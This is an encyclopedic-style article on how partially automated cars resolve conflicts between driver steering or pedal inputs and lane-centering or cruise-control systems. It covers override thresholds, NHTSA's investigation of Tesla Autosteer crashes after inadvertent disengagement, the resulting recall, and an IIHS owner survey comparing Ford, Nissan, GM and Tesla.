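# Control conflicts between driver and automation in partially automated cars

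## How a driver and an assistance system act on the same controls

A partially automated car can steer, accelerate and brake by itself while a driver supervises. The driver can still use the steering wheel and pedals at any moment, so commands from two sources reach the same steering gear, engine and brakes. A control conflict arises when these commands differ. For example, the driver may steer left around a pothole while the car's steering function pulls back to the middle of the lane, or press the accelerator while the cruise control brakes for a lorry ahead. Manufacturers have to decide in advance which command prevails, at what point, and what the car does afterwards.

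Partially automated cars are Level 2 in SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed together, on a sustained basis and within limited conditions. The driver still has to watch for objects and events, respond to them, and supervise the system. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, uses the same definition in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes. Under the order, the driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task".

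Under J3016, the driver chooses when to switch the system on and off, and the system disengages immediately on the driver's request. A request can take many forms, so the car's software has to classify the driver's inputs. Pressing a cancel button is plainly a request, but the meaning of a hand leaning on the wheel for half a second is much less clear.

Level 2 usually combines two functions that run together, according to *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS* by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car when needed to keep its distance from the one ahead. Lane centering steers continuously to hold the car near the middle of its lane. Most Level 2 cars also have safeguards that act only briefly. Automatic emergency braking starts when the car predicts a collision, and lane keeping assist makes a short steering correction when the car is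 about to leave its lane. J3016 (*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*) does not classify either safeguard as driving automation, because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. Cancelling the Level 2 system does not necessarily cancel the safeguards, so a driver who has switched lane centering off may still feel the wheel move when the car nears a lane line.

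### At the steering wheel

In most cars, a column connects the steering wheel to a small gear. The gear pushes a toothed rack sideways, and the rack turns the front wheels. Electric power steering adds a motor to the column or the rack. In a report on research by the US government's Volpe transportation centre with NHTSA, Becker describes a system that combines the driver's input with torque from the motor and passes the combined force on mechanically.

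The control unit sets the amount of assistance according to how hard the driver turns the wheel. The steering column contains a torsion bar, a slim rod that twists slightly under load. When the driver turns the wheel against the resistance of the tyres, the bar twists, and a magnetic sensor converts the twist into an electrical signal. The control unit converts this signal into a torque in newton metres (N·m) and makes the motor push in the direction the driver is turning.

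Lane centering uses the same motor to keep the car in the middle of its lane. A camera locates the lane markings, a computer calculates the steering angle needed, and a control loop drives the motor until the steering reaches that angle. The driver and the motor turn the same shaft, so the torque from one either adds to or opposes the torque from the other.

Engineers can tune how strongly the motor holds its target angle against the driver. Fuchs and colleagues describe blended control, in which the car combines the outputs of the power-assistance loop and the angle loop, each with its own weight. A heavy weight on the angle loop keeps the car firmly centered, both in bends and on the straight, but tends to reject the driver's input. A light weight makes the car easy to steer but worse at following the lane. *Pairdriver Steering Collaborative Control for Automated Driving* (Shoji, Nakade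 and colleagues, 2023), also from JTEKT, describes the stiff end of this range, where the angle controller treats the driver's push as a disturbance and corrects it, much as it would a gust of crosswind.

The driver's intention is hard to detect from the torsion bar alone. The sensor measures the difference in torque between the two ends of the bar, which, according to Fuchs and colleagues, equals the driver's torque only in steady state. If the motor turns the column quickly, the steering wheel's inertia twists the bar even when nobody is touching the wheel. The size of the torque also doesn't show whether the driver or the system is leading. To determine this, Fuchs and colleagues multiply the driver's torque by the speed at which the wheel is turning. A positive result means that the driver is turning the wheel, and a negative result means that the wheel is moving the driver's arms.

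A General Motors patent from the same field, Lee and Litkouhi (2015), in *System and method for enhanced steering override detection during automated lane centering*, tackles the problem with a prediction. At short intervals, for example every 10 milliseconds, a computer works out what torque to expect if the driver is not trying to take over. It uses a model of the steering as a rotating mass with a damper and a spring:

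$$I\ddot{\delta} + c\dot{\delta} + k\delta = \tau_{driver} + \tau_{expected} + \tau_{align}$$

Here $\delta$ is the measured steering angle, $I$, $c$ and $k$ are the inertia, damping and stiffness of the steering, and $\tau_{align}$ is the torque that the steering produces without any input from driver or automation. With no hands on the wheel, $\tau_{driver}$ is zero. If the measured torque then differs from the expected torque by more than a set amount, lane centering switches off. A second test compares the measured and expected steering angles in the same way. GM's production cars may work differently from the method in the patent.

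### At the pedals

The accelerator pedal in a modern car is a position sensor. Its signal is a request for more or less drive, and adaptive cruise control sends its own requests. Braking requests can come from the brake pedal, cruise control or automatic emergency braking. Many cars keep a hydraulic path between the brake pedal and the brakes, so the driver can still apply the brakes directly. But software has to rank a driver's request to speed up against the system's request to slow down, because no mechanical part does so.

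The driver therefore feels nothing at the accelerator like the tug at the steering wheel. When pressing the accelerator overrides the cruise control's braking, the pedal feels the same as usual, and the driver can tell only from the car's motion or a message on the display. Steering is more like the accelerator in steer-by-wire cars, which have no column joining the wheel to the rack, because a motor has to generate any opposing force the driver is meant to feel.

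Pressing the accelerator usually overrides the system's support temporarily, and the support returns by itself when the driver releases the pedal. Pressing the brake usually switches the support off until the driver switches it on again. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), a survey of owners for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes this behavior for the Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan systems studied in 2023 and 2024.

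The asymmetry makes some sense, because a driver who accelerates often wants a little more speed for a few seconds, say to pass a lorry, while one who brakes may well have seen something the sensors missed. However, the support stays off for as long as the driver's foot is on the accelerator, whatever the reason. As worded, the rule also covers "system support" as a whole and leaves unclear whether the steering support continues during that time.

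### Five responses to a conflict

Steering has no rule as widely shared as the one for the pedals. When a driver turns the wheel against lane centering, the system can resist or overrule the driver, blend the driver's input with its own, suspend itself, or deactivate, and one car may do more than one of these in a single manoeuvre.

A system that resists keeps pushing towards its own target angle until the driver overrides it by pushing harder, while a system that blends lets both inputs shape the path. Shoji and colleagues built a blending controller that uses the driver's torque to calculate how far the driver intends to turn, adds that to the automation's planned angle, and steers to the sum. In a test on a winding road, the driver moved the car away from roadworks for about six seconds without switching anything off. A small torque at the wheel pointed back towards the planned path throughout,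 and the car returned to it afterwards.

Suspension and deactivation both remove the system's steering, but a suspended function comes back when the driver's input ends, while a deactivated one stays off until the driver switches it on. In *An Assessement Approach to Assisted Driving Systems*, Grover, Avery and Tough compared ten cars on sale in 2018 at the British test centre Thatcham Research. A robot steered each car half a metre sideways within its lane, first with the assistance off and then with it on. In the Tesla Model S, the peak torque almost doubled with the assistance on, compared with increases of under five per cent in the Mercedes, Audi, DS, Hyundai and BMW. The Tesla, which resisted most, was also the only car whose steering assistance then switched off completely. The other nine either kept steering throughout or paused and resumed shortly after the car was back in the centre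 of the lane. This shows that how strongly a system resists the driver and whether it stays available afterwards are separate design choices. These results come from ten cars on a test track with 2018 software, so they are limited evidence about cars on sale now.

Overruling means that the system's command takes effect even though the driver is actively opposing it. *Shared lateral control with on-line adaptation of the automation degree* (2020) describes an experimental controller that does this. In one reported test, the driver applied torque to change lanes while a monitoring unit classed the driver as distracted or tired, and the controller raised its assistance to the maximum and prevented the manoeuvre. When the assistance was set low, the driver changed lanes without difficulty. Shoji and colleagues, whose design otherwise favours sharing, would also give the automation priority during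 emergency avoidance. Overruling is hard to reconcile with Level 2, where the driver is responsible and may disengage the system at will. The argument for it rests on cases where the driver is impaired or has no time to react, so it depends on how well the sensors identify those cases.

### The override threshold

Any system that suspends or deactivates in response to driver input needs an override threshold, the size of input at which it does so.

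Suppose lane centering behaves like a spring and resists with 0.3 N·m for every degree that the driver turns the steering wheel away from the system's target. Holding the wheel 5 degrees off target then takes 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 N·m. Suppose also that the threshold is 2.5 N·m. The driver reaches it at 2.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 8.3 degrees. At that point the system lets go and its resistance falls from 2.5 N·m to nothing, while the driver's arms are still pushing with 2.5 N·m. The push is suddenly unopposed, and the wheel jumps further in the direction in which the driver was already turning it. (The example ignores the tyres, which pull the wheel back too, and treats the arms as a plain force. If the arms also act as a spring, the wheel settles at an angle that depends on both stiffnesses.)

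On a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, a torque of 2.5 N·m amounts to 13 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of 1.3 kilograms. A driver could produce that by accident when reaching for something on the passenger seat or letting an arm hang from the wheel. Raising the threshold to 5 N·m makes an accident less likely, but in the same example the driver must now turn the wheel almost 17 degrees against growing resistance, and the jump when the system switches off is twice as strong. Lowering it to 1 N·m makes taking over easy, but the system then switches off at about 3 degrees, which a hand resting on the wheel might trigger.

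The central dilemma of steering override is how much steering input should switch the system off. If the threshold is low, the driver can switch it off by accident, possibly without noticing. The best-known examples are Tesla crashes that happened after Autosteer had switched off in this way. If the threshold is high, the driver has to steer hard against the system to override it. Some systems already resist so strongly that owners complain of the system "fighting" them, according to Mueller and colleagues.

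No single override threshold suits all conditions, either. Lee and Litkouhi note that steering takes more torque at low speed, so a system may mistake a slight movement of the wheel for an override. At high speed, the danger is that the system misses a real override. If the threshold is too high, the driver may turn too far while trying to regain control, and the late release then jerks the wheel. They propose varying the expected torque and the thresholds with speed and road curvature.

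Lane keeping assist can also steer too strongly or too weakly. *A Study on Shared Steering Control in Driving Experience Perspective* (2018) reports trials in which a high correcting torque made the wheel feel heavy and moved the car abruptly, while a low torque let the car leave the lane. Corrections that started late were abrupt, and those that started early made the wheel vibrate.

Engineers can ease the dilemma by limiting the automation's force or by controlling how the system releases it. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) caps the automation's torque at 5 N·m so that the driver can always overpower it. Mueller and colleagues describe how some manufacturers make the resistance high when the driver first turns the wheel, then reduce it rapidly as the driver keeps turning. The system therefore resists accidental nudges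 firmly but does not release suddenly during a deliberate turn.

United Nations rules and European safety ratings both encourage light steering. The rules limit the force a driver may need, and Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, scores it. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* (2026) gives a car full marks for steering effort if, with lane centering on, the driver needs no more than 2.5 N·m to swerve around an imaginary pothole or make a partial lane change. Above that figure, the score depends on how much the system increases the effort compared with steering without it, and it reaches zero when the effort doubles. The 2.5 N·m figure measures the effort of the manoeuvre and does not indicate a car's switch-off threshold.

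### Forces and beliefs

When the driver and the automation have different plans, they apply conflicting forces to the steering wheel, and the driver feels the conflict as torque. The 2022 modelling study distinguishes disagreements over the manoeuvre from disagreements over the path. In its example of a manoeuvre disagreement, the driver wants to overtake, but the automation stays in the lane because there is a vehicle in the driver's blind spot. As this example shows, the automation can be aware of a hazard the driver has not seen. In a path disagreement, both are carrying out the same manoeuvre but along different lines.

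A conflict of beliefs, usually called mode confusion, occurs when the driver is wrong about whether they or the system is in control. It need not produce any torque. Mueller and colleagues define mode confusion as confusing one operating status for another. Their example is a driver who thinks the support is off and is not ready when the car makes a steering adjustment. The reverse error is harder to notice and probably worse. A driver nudges the wheel, which switches off lane centering, but still believes the car is steering. On a straight road, the driver may not discover the mistake until the car fails to follow a bend.

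The system's response to driver steering affects both kinds of conflict, and can reduce one while increasing the other. One argument for switching lane centering off whenever the driver steers is that drivers should be less confused if only one party steers at a time. Mueller and colleagues doubt that owners understand it that way. Keeping lane centering on avoids an unnoticed switch-off, but the driver then has to judge how much of the steering the car is doing.

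A clear signal at the moment of change would help under any of these designs. Euro NCAP gives points to cars that add a sound or a noticeable vibration when the level of assistance drops. The causes listed for that test are unfavourable environmental conditions and blocked or failed sensors. They do not include the driver switching off the assistance by steering, but a car loses points in a separate test if its lane centering fails to continue or resume after the driver steers.

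## Tesla Autosteer: crashes after the driver's steering switched it off

The best-documented accidental overrides come from a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla long used that name for the combination of Autosteer, its lane-centering system, and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC). NHTSA opened the investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on. In June 2022 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, which covered about two million cars and ran until April 2024. Many of the crashes were collisions with something in plain view, but investigators also found more than a hundred in which the car left its lane after the driver's steering had apparently switched Autosteer off.

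### Steering off, cruise on

Autosteer resisted drivers who tried to adjust the car's path by hand, and it switched off when they turned the wheel hard enough, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering unless the driver noticed that Autosteer was off and took over.

Tesla designed Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) to stay on when the driver's steering switched off Autosteer. In the 2018 Model 3 manual, Tesla told owners that TACC "remains active" in this case, and that they had to cancel it separately with the gear lever or the brake pedal. This makes some sense, since a driver who steers around a pothole may still want cruise control.

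However, Tesla also used steering torque to check that the driver was holding the wheel. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, the system in older Model S cars detects hands when it meets slight resistance as the wheel turns, or when the driver turns the wheel very lightly, "without enough force to take over steering". The driver's torque has to be high enough to register as a hand but low enough not to cancel the automated steering. In an early Model S manual, next to the prompt to hold the wheel, Tesla warned drivers not to apply any steering, because doing so cancels Autosteer. In the 2020 Model 3 manual, Tesla wrote that turning force cancels it, "even a slight amount". Read literally, these warnings mean that even the light force that registers a hand would cancel Autosteer.

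A driver in the left-hand seat might be travelling at 110 km/h with one hand hanging from the right side of the wheel. The weight of the arm produces a small clockwise torque, which the car detects as a hand on the wheel, so no reminder appears. If the driver then leans over to pick something up from the passenger seat, the arm pulls harder. Once the torque passes the threshold, Autosteer switches off and the wheel jumps a little further. A chime sounds and the steering icon on the display turns grey. But the car does not slow down, and a driver looking elsewhere could mistake the chime for another reminder to hold the wheel.

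How long the driver has to notice depends on the road. Suppose the lane is 3.6 metres wide and the car 1.9 metres, which leaves 0.85 metres on each side, and suppose that a 3-metre shoulder separates the lane from a barrier. A car at 110 km/h covers 30.6 metres per second. If the pull leaves it pointing 2 degrees off the direction of the road, it moves sideways at about 1.07 metres per second. It crosses the lane line after 0.8 seconds and reaches the barrier after 3.6. In a bend, the car can leave the road even if the pull has not turned it at all. When a car runs straight on in a bend of radius $R$, its sideways distance $y$ from the lane's path grows with the square of time:

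$$y \approx \frac{v^2t^2}{2R}, \qquad t \approx \frac{\sqrt{2Ry}}{v}$$

On a gentle motorway curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, the car crosses the line after about 1.3 seconds and reaches the barrier after 2.9.

The dimensions are invented, but the results resemble what NHTSA found. In some crashes, a steering input exceeded the override threshold and the car drifted out of its lane. In others, intermittent steering inputs together changed the car's heading enough to take it out of the lane. Usually the car left the road without hitting another vehicle first.

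### The crash counts

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use at the time or shortly before. For the 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, investigators made detailed assessments from onboard video, event data recorders and vehicle logs. For the other 510, from August 2022 to August 2023, they worked mainly from the narratives in Tesla's mandatory crash reports and had video and logs for only some of them. They gave their assessment a confidence level when video and logs were missing.

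NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), explains that the agency set aside 489 of the 956 crashes, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not fully in use. The 489 include 75 crashes involving FSD Beta, the forerunner of Tesla's FSD (Supervised), so the override count does not cover that system. The other 467 divide as follows.

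| Type of crash | Detailed set | Supplementary set | Total | Fatal crashes | Injuries, detailed set only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the car struck a vehicle, object or person in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 | 49 |
| Loss of control on a low-traction road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 | 3 |
| Inadvertent steering override | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 | 1 |

Inadvertent override accounts for almost a quarter of the relevant crashes but none of the 14 deaths, which all occurred in frontal crashes. In the detailed set, about one person was injured for every three frontal crashes, while the 55 override crashes injured one person in total. This may be because a car drifting into a barrier usually hits it at a shallow angle, whereas many of the frontal crashes involved a large difference in speed.

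In the low-traction departures, the cars also left the lane as soon as lane centering was lost. But these departures began with the tyres losing grip, typically on a wet road, rather than with the driver's steering.

The override count is as large in the supplementary set as in the detailed set, though the supplementary set covers one year rather than four and a half. Because the number of Teslas on the road and the way crashes reached NHTSA both changed between the periods, the counts do not show that the problem was growing.

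In 43 of the 55 detailed override cases, the crash came less than five seconds after the driver's torque had overridden Autosteer. NHTSA calls this "almost all" of the cases, which overstates 78 per cent. Few of these drivers can have travelled far while wrongly believing that the car was steering. Most had a few seconds to notice the chime or the drift, look up and correct the course. A clearer icon on the display would probably come too late for many of them, while a car that resumed steering by itself would not depend on the driver noticing anything.

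### Drivers who did not react

In the frontal crashes NHTSA investigated in EA22-002, the drivers mostly did too little, and conflicting input was not the main problem. NHTSA could establish the driver's response in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82 per cent of them, and steered that late or not at all in 78 per cent.

These drivers often had time to react. For 109 of the 143 detailed frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before the crash. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten, and for less than two seconds in only eight. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, for example, a Model Y at highway speed struck the side of a lorry turning across its path. After inspecting the car and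 the scene, NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time.

The percentages cover only crashes, so they leave out drivers who saw the hazard and braked in time to avoid one. NHTSA also gave no matching figure for Tesla drivers who crashed without Autopilot, some of whom must have reacted late too. The percentages therefore cannot show how often Autopilot users fail to respond, or how much of that failure Autopilot caused. They do show that a rule giving the driver's steering priority would have made no difference in most of these crashes, because the driver did not steer.

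The frontal and override crashes also share a cause. NHTSA attributed the override crashes to driver disengagement "coupled with the Autopilot system design". A driver who was watching the road could usually correct a drift within a second or two, so the car left the road when the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer and then failed to steer. Yet the drivers in the crashes had satisfied Tesla's pre-recall monitoring of their engagement. A hand resting on the wheel could help to satisfy that check while the driver looked elsewhere, and a little more weight from the same hand could switch off Autosteer.

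### The comparison with other manufacturers

NHTSA also sent questions to other manufacturers. Teslarati's *NHTSA wants Tesla to explain why it improved Autopilot safety* lists twelve, including BMW, Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen. The agency also tested some rival systems and found that when the driver steered, they suspended lane centering and then reactivated it without further action by the driver. Autosteer resisted the driver's steering and then deactivated, which NHTSA argued "can discourage drivers' involvement in the driving task".

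The argument is plausible. A driver who wants a little more room beside a lorry has to push against the motor, and pushing too hard switches Autosteer off, so the driver has to switch it back on. After a few attempts it is easier to leave the wheel alone. But NHTSA published no torque measurements and did not name the cars it had tested. It also did not measure how much less drivers steer when the wheel resists. Mueller and colleagues' survey of owners is more informative on that question. Thatcham's 2018 test of a Model S independently supports the description of Autosteer itself.

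Changing the override threshold alone could not fix both problems NHTSA criticized, because raising it would reduce accidental overrides but increase the resistance to steering. Suspending Autosteer while the driver steers, instead of switching it off, avoids much of this tradeoff. An accidental pull then interrupts Autosteer only while the pull lasts, so the threshold can be low without the same drawback.

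More broadly, the agency criticised Tesla for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to engage and had high control authority. It called Tesla "an industry outlier" for this mismatch. The override rule was one part of that judgement, along with the driver monitoring, the roads on which Autopilot would operate and the name "Autopilot".

### How firm the evidence is

These documents give crash counts but no crash rates, so they don't show how dangerous a single override was, or whether Teslas had more crashes of this kind than rival cars. NHTSA (2022) asked Tesla for mileage with and without the system engaged, but published no rate of crashes per mile or per override. Drivers who deliberately take the wheel from Autosteer also leave TACC on, and presumably nearly all of these overrides end without incident.

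The crash count is also incomplete. Tesla largely received data automatically only from crashes that set off an airbag, a belt tensioner or a similar device, and NHTSA found that only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved an airbag. A scrape against a barrier after an override could easily go unrecorded. Other manufacturers mostly relied on customers to report crashes, which lowers their totals for reasons unrelated to safety. NHTSA acknowledged this and did not base its conclusions on a simple comparison of counts.

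Calling these deactivations "inadvertent" goes further than NHTSA did, which wrote that drivers "may have inadvertently or unknowingly deactivated Autosteer". In 2022 the agency requested data on each crash, including whether the car detected hands on the wheel and when the driver steered, braked or accelerated. Such data can show that steering torque crossed the threshold and that no correction followed, but not what the driver intended. A driver who swerved on purpose to avoid debris and then lost control might leave a similar record. Video would settle some cases. Investigators often had only Tesla's narrative for the 56 cases added later, so the 55 detailed cases are stronger evidence.

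The request also covered any crash in which the system had been engaged during the previous 30 seconds, so the analysis included crashes where Autopilot had ended its control just before impact. Without such a window, the statistics would leave out crashes in which the driver's steering had switched Autosteer off, because it was no longer active at impact.

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla wrote that it was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve NHTSA's investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It stressed that the driver is the operator of the car and must keep both hands and attention on the task. It had identified nine warranty claims that might be related. NHTSA later wrote that its own findings aligned with Tesla's conclusion. That statement is accurate for the defect as the recall describes it, but it omits Tesla's disagreement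 with the agency's analysis.

In a statement reported by EV inFocus, Tesla also defended Autopilot by citing one crash per 4.85 million miles with the system in the last quarter of 2022, compared with one per 1.4 million miles for Tesla drivers not using it. The comparison is weak because Autosteer is intended mainly for controlled-access highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads even without Autosteer. According to NHTSA, Tesla's published rates also typically count only crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Even a sound comparison would not show whether Autosteer switches off safely when the driver steers, since a system can reduce crashes overall and still have a dangerous way of switching off.

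### What the recall changed

Tesla filed recall 23V-838 for 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023 and delivered the remedy as a software update. One danger, according to the filing, is that a driver may "fail to recognize when the feature is canceled or not engaged".

One of the five changes affected steering overrides. Drivers had normally pulled the stalk twice to switch on Autopilot and once to start TACC alone. The update added an option to start both functions with a single pull. With that option on, a steering override cancels TACC as well as Autosteer, so the car slows more noticeably, which alerts the driver. The other changes added more checks on the driver's attention near traffic controls and just after engagement, suspended Autopilot for a week after repeated inattention, and enlarged the visual alerts. NHTSA's account of the remedy includes no change to the steering resistance or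 the override threshold, and Autosteer still did not resume by itself after an override.

The slowdown is useful mainly because the driver feels it at once, even while looking away from the display. It would also make an impact milder. If a car at 110 km/h slowed by 1.5 metres per second every second once both functions were off, it would still be doing about 90 km/h after 3.6 seconds, roughly when the car in the earlier example reached the barrier.

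On cars already on the road, however, the option was off by default. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) records that owners had to find it in a menu and could change the setting at any time, even while driving. A car therefore had the remedy once the software arrived, whether or not the new override rule was active. By the end of 2025, Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The number of drivers who chose the single pull is unknown.

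### The follow-up query

NHTSA closed EA22-002 on 25 April 2024 and the same day opened a new investigation, RQ24-009, into whether the recall had worked. Its reasons, given in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), included crashes of updated cars and the fact that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy" (Fortune, 2024).

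By then the agency had counted 20 relevant crashes of cars with the remedy installed, none with reported injuries. Nine were frontal, six happened on low-traction roads and five followed an inadvertent override. Five out of 20 is close to the share before the recall, but 20 crashes are far too few to show that nothing had changed. NHTSA did not say whether any of the five drivers had turned on the single-pull option. If none had, the crashes would show that the default was wrong, but not whether the option itself works.

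In a May 2024 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing information, including weekly numbers of cars with the option on and off, any prediction of how many crashes the option would prevent, and the reasons for not making it the default. Tesla requested confidential treatment for its entire first response, so there is no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). In late August, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until 4 September to submit some remaining attachments.

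The status of RQ24-009 is unclear. No public finding, closing notice or upgrade has come to light. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) counted five open federal investigations of Tesla in April 2026. Those it describes concern late crash reports, door handles and traffic violations by FSD. RQ24-009 is not among them, but its absence from a news article is weak evidence that the query has ended.

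Outsiders still find it hard to check individual cases. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, a 2024 Model Y left Interstate 35 in Missouri and its driver died. Tesla reported that driver assistance had been engaged but redacted its filing. None of the 111 earlier cases involved a death, but this crash shows why the same cannot be assumed of later years, even though it is not evidence of an override.

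### Autosteer and FSD (Supervised) in current manuals

A driver who takes over the steering can still turn Autosteer off while leaving TACC on. According to Tesla's *Autosteer*, in the 2026 Model 3 manual, this depends on a setting that some cars do not have. TACC stays on under "Double Click" but cancels along with Autosteer under "Single Click". Pressing the accelerator can produce the reverse state, in which the car steers but does not brake for obstacles. Drivers who want to use TACC without Autosteer must choose Double Click, and so accept the riskier override rule.

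FSD (Supervised) has moved away from that rule. In December 2024, Tesla still told Cybertruck owners that TACC remained active after they disengaged FSD by steering. The 2026 Model S edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* still states that manual steering disengages the system, but it omits the sentence about TACC and states that neither TACC nor Autosteer is available while FSD is enabled. This implies that the car no longer falls back to cruise control alone. The manual does not describe any automatic return of steering after an ordinary override.

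In September 2026 Tesla took a different approach, announcing that FSD version 14.3.9 may switch itself on if the car detects that the driver has "accidentally disengaged FSD", according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving*. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving will now overtake manual driving to avoid disaster* (2026) gives the example of a small steering nudge that switches FSD off at the worst moment. Such a system could correct a drifting car's path within the few seconds that most of the drivers in EA22-002 had. But it has to distinguish accidental from deliberate disengagements, which investigators could do only tentatively even with logs and hours to study them. Missing an accidental disengagement leaves the driver no worse off than before, but mistaking a deliberate override for an accident takes the steering back from a driver who meant to have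 it. Tesla has not published how often it expects the system to intervene or how it will handle false alarms.

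## Ford, Nissan, GM and Tesla: lane centering that stays on or switches off when the driver steers

Tesla switches lane centering off when the driver steers. This is one of several rules in use, and overtaking shows how they differ. A driver passing a wide lorry on a motorway often moves to the far side of the lane for extra room. If the lorry is 18 metres long and the car is 5 metres long and 10 km/h faster, the driver has to hold that position for about eight seconds.

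In a Ford with BlueCruise or a Nissan with ProPILOT Assist, lane centering stays on for those eight seconds while the driver chooses the car's position in the lane. The driver feels the system's small corrections through the wheel, and the car keeps steering when the driver stops. Mueller and colleagues call this cooperative steering, which at minimum requires lane centering to stay on while the driver steers within the lane.

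In a Tesla on Autopilot, the same movement switches Autosteer off. The driver steers past the lorry unaided and has to switch Autosteer on again afterwards. GM's Super Cruise also stops centering, but if it can detect the lane lines, it can resume by itself once the driver has re-centered the car in the lane and stopped steering. Even then there can be a lag, according to *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's own account of the study. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on some roads, so a driver might well let go as soon as the car looks centered, and nobody would be steering until the lag ended.

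These descriptions fit the cars as they were in 2023 and early 2024. In January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autosteer on new cars and left only Traffic-Aware Cruise Control as standard, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). Edmunds reports the change for the United States, where buyers who want lane centering now have to pay $99 a month for FSD (Supervised). FSD, like Autosteer, disengages when the driver steers, so new Teslas with lane centering still respond to steering in much the same way.

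It is less clear what Ford, Nissan and GM have done in their 2025 and 2026 models, because the ratings table in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* lists no model year after 2024.

### What 1,260 owners said they would do

Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 US owners online between August 2023 and March 2024, about 315 for each of the four makes. All of them used the system at least sometimes and had passed a screening task that required finding, on a picture of the display, where the car shows that it is helping to steer.

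The owners watched three videos filmed on an interstate in Virginia from a car of their own make, with the automation switched on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a large pickup towing a trailer, whose wheels were on the lane line nearest the car. In the third, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane several times, then settled on the same line while the car went past. After each video, the owners chose what they would do with the steering and how many hands they would keep on the wheel.

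| System | When the driver steers | Hands-free driving | Would steer to one side: clear road / steady pickup / swerving pickup | Would have no hands on the wheel, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise | Stays on | On some roads | 22% / 39% / 44% | 11% / 7% / 7% |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Stays on | No | 22% / 37% / 41% | 4% / 4% / 3% |
| GM Super Cruise | Stops, can return by itself | On some roads | 16% / 33% / 33% | 9% / 10% / 11% |
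| Tesla Autopilot | Switches off | No | 11% / 27% / 33% | 7% / 8% / 9% |

After the researchers adjusted for what each person would do without the system, Ford and Nissan owners, whose systems are cooperative, were 36 per cent more likely than GM and Tesla owners to say they would steer to one side on the clear road. They were 26 per cent more likely to say so with the steady pickup and 29 per cent more likely with the swerving one. The 36 per cent figure is the least certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3 to 77 per cent.

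These are relative likelihoods. The statistical model produces odds ratios, which exaggerate differences when an answer is common, so Mueller and colleagues converted them:

$$\text{relative likelihood} = \frac{OR}{(1-P_0) + P_0 \times OR}$$

Here $OR$ is the odds ratio and $P_0$ is the share of GM and Tesla owners who gave the answer. With the steady pickup, $P_0$ was about 30 per cent, so "26 per cent more likely" means that about 38 in 100 owners of cooperative systems would steer to one side, compared with 30 in 100 GM and Tesla owners. The corresponding odds ratio is about 1.42, which could be misread as "42 per cent more likely".

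After the researchers adjusted for how often people usually drove hands-free, owners of cooperative systems were 40 per cent less likely than other owners to choose no hands on the wheel with the steady pickup, and 48 per cent less likely with the swerving one. The two groups did not clearly differ when the road was clear. These differences involve few people, because around nine in ten owners of every make would have had at least one hand on the wheel. Before adjustment, roughly 5.5 per cent of owners of cooperative systems chose no hands with the steady pickup, compared with 9 per cent of other owners, a difference of about 22 people in the whole survey.

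### Does the steering rule explain the difference?

People in the survey watched a video for less than half a minute and then said what they would do, without steering anything themselves. Drivers answering at home may also imagine being more careful than they would be an hour into a motorway journey.

The number of systems is a bigger problem than the number of owners. All owners of the same make had the same steering rule, so the study compares two makes, Ford and Nissan, with two others, GM and Tesla. Any other difference between the two pairs would look like an effect of cooperative steering. The confidence intervals don't account for this because they reflect only the number of people who answered.

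The owners also chose their cars, and some of their answers suggest that the groups already drove differently. On the clear road with the automation switched off, 27 per cent of Ford owners and 29 per cent of Nissan owners said they would steer to one side, compared with 19 per cent for GM and 16 per cent for Tesla. The adjustment is meant to remove this difference, and it shrinks the clear-road result from about 63 per cent in the raw answers to 36 per cent. But it relies on the same person's answer to a second hypothetical question.

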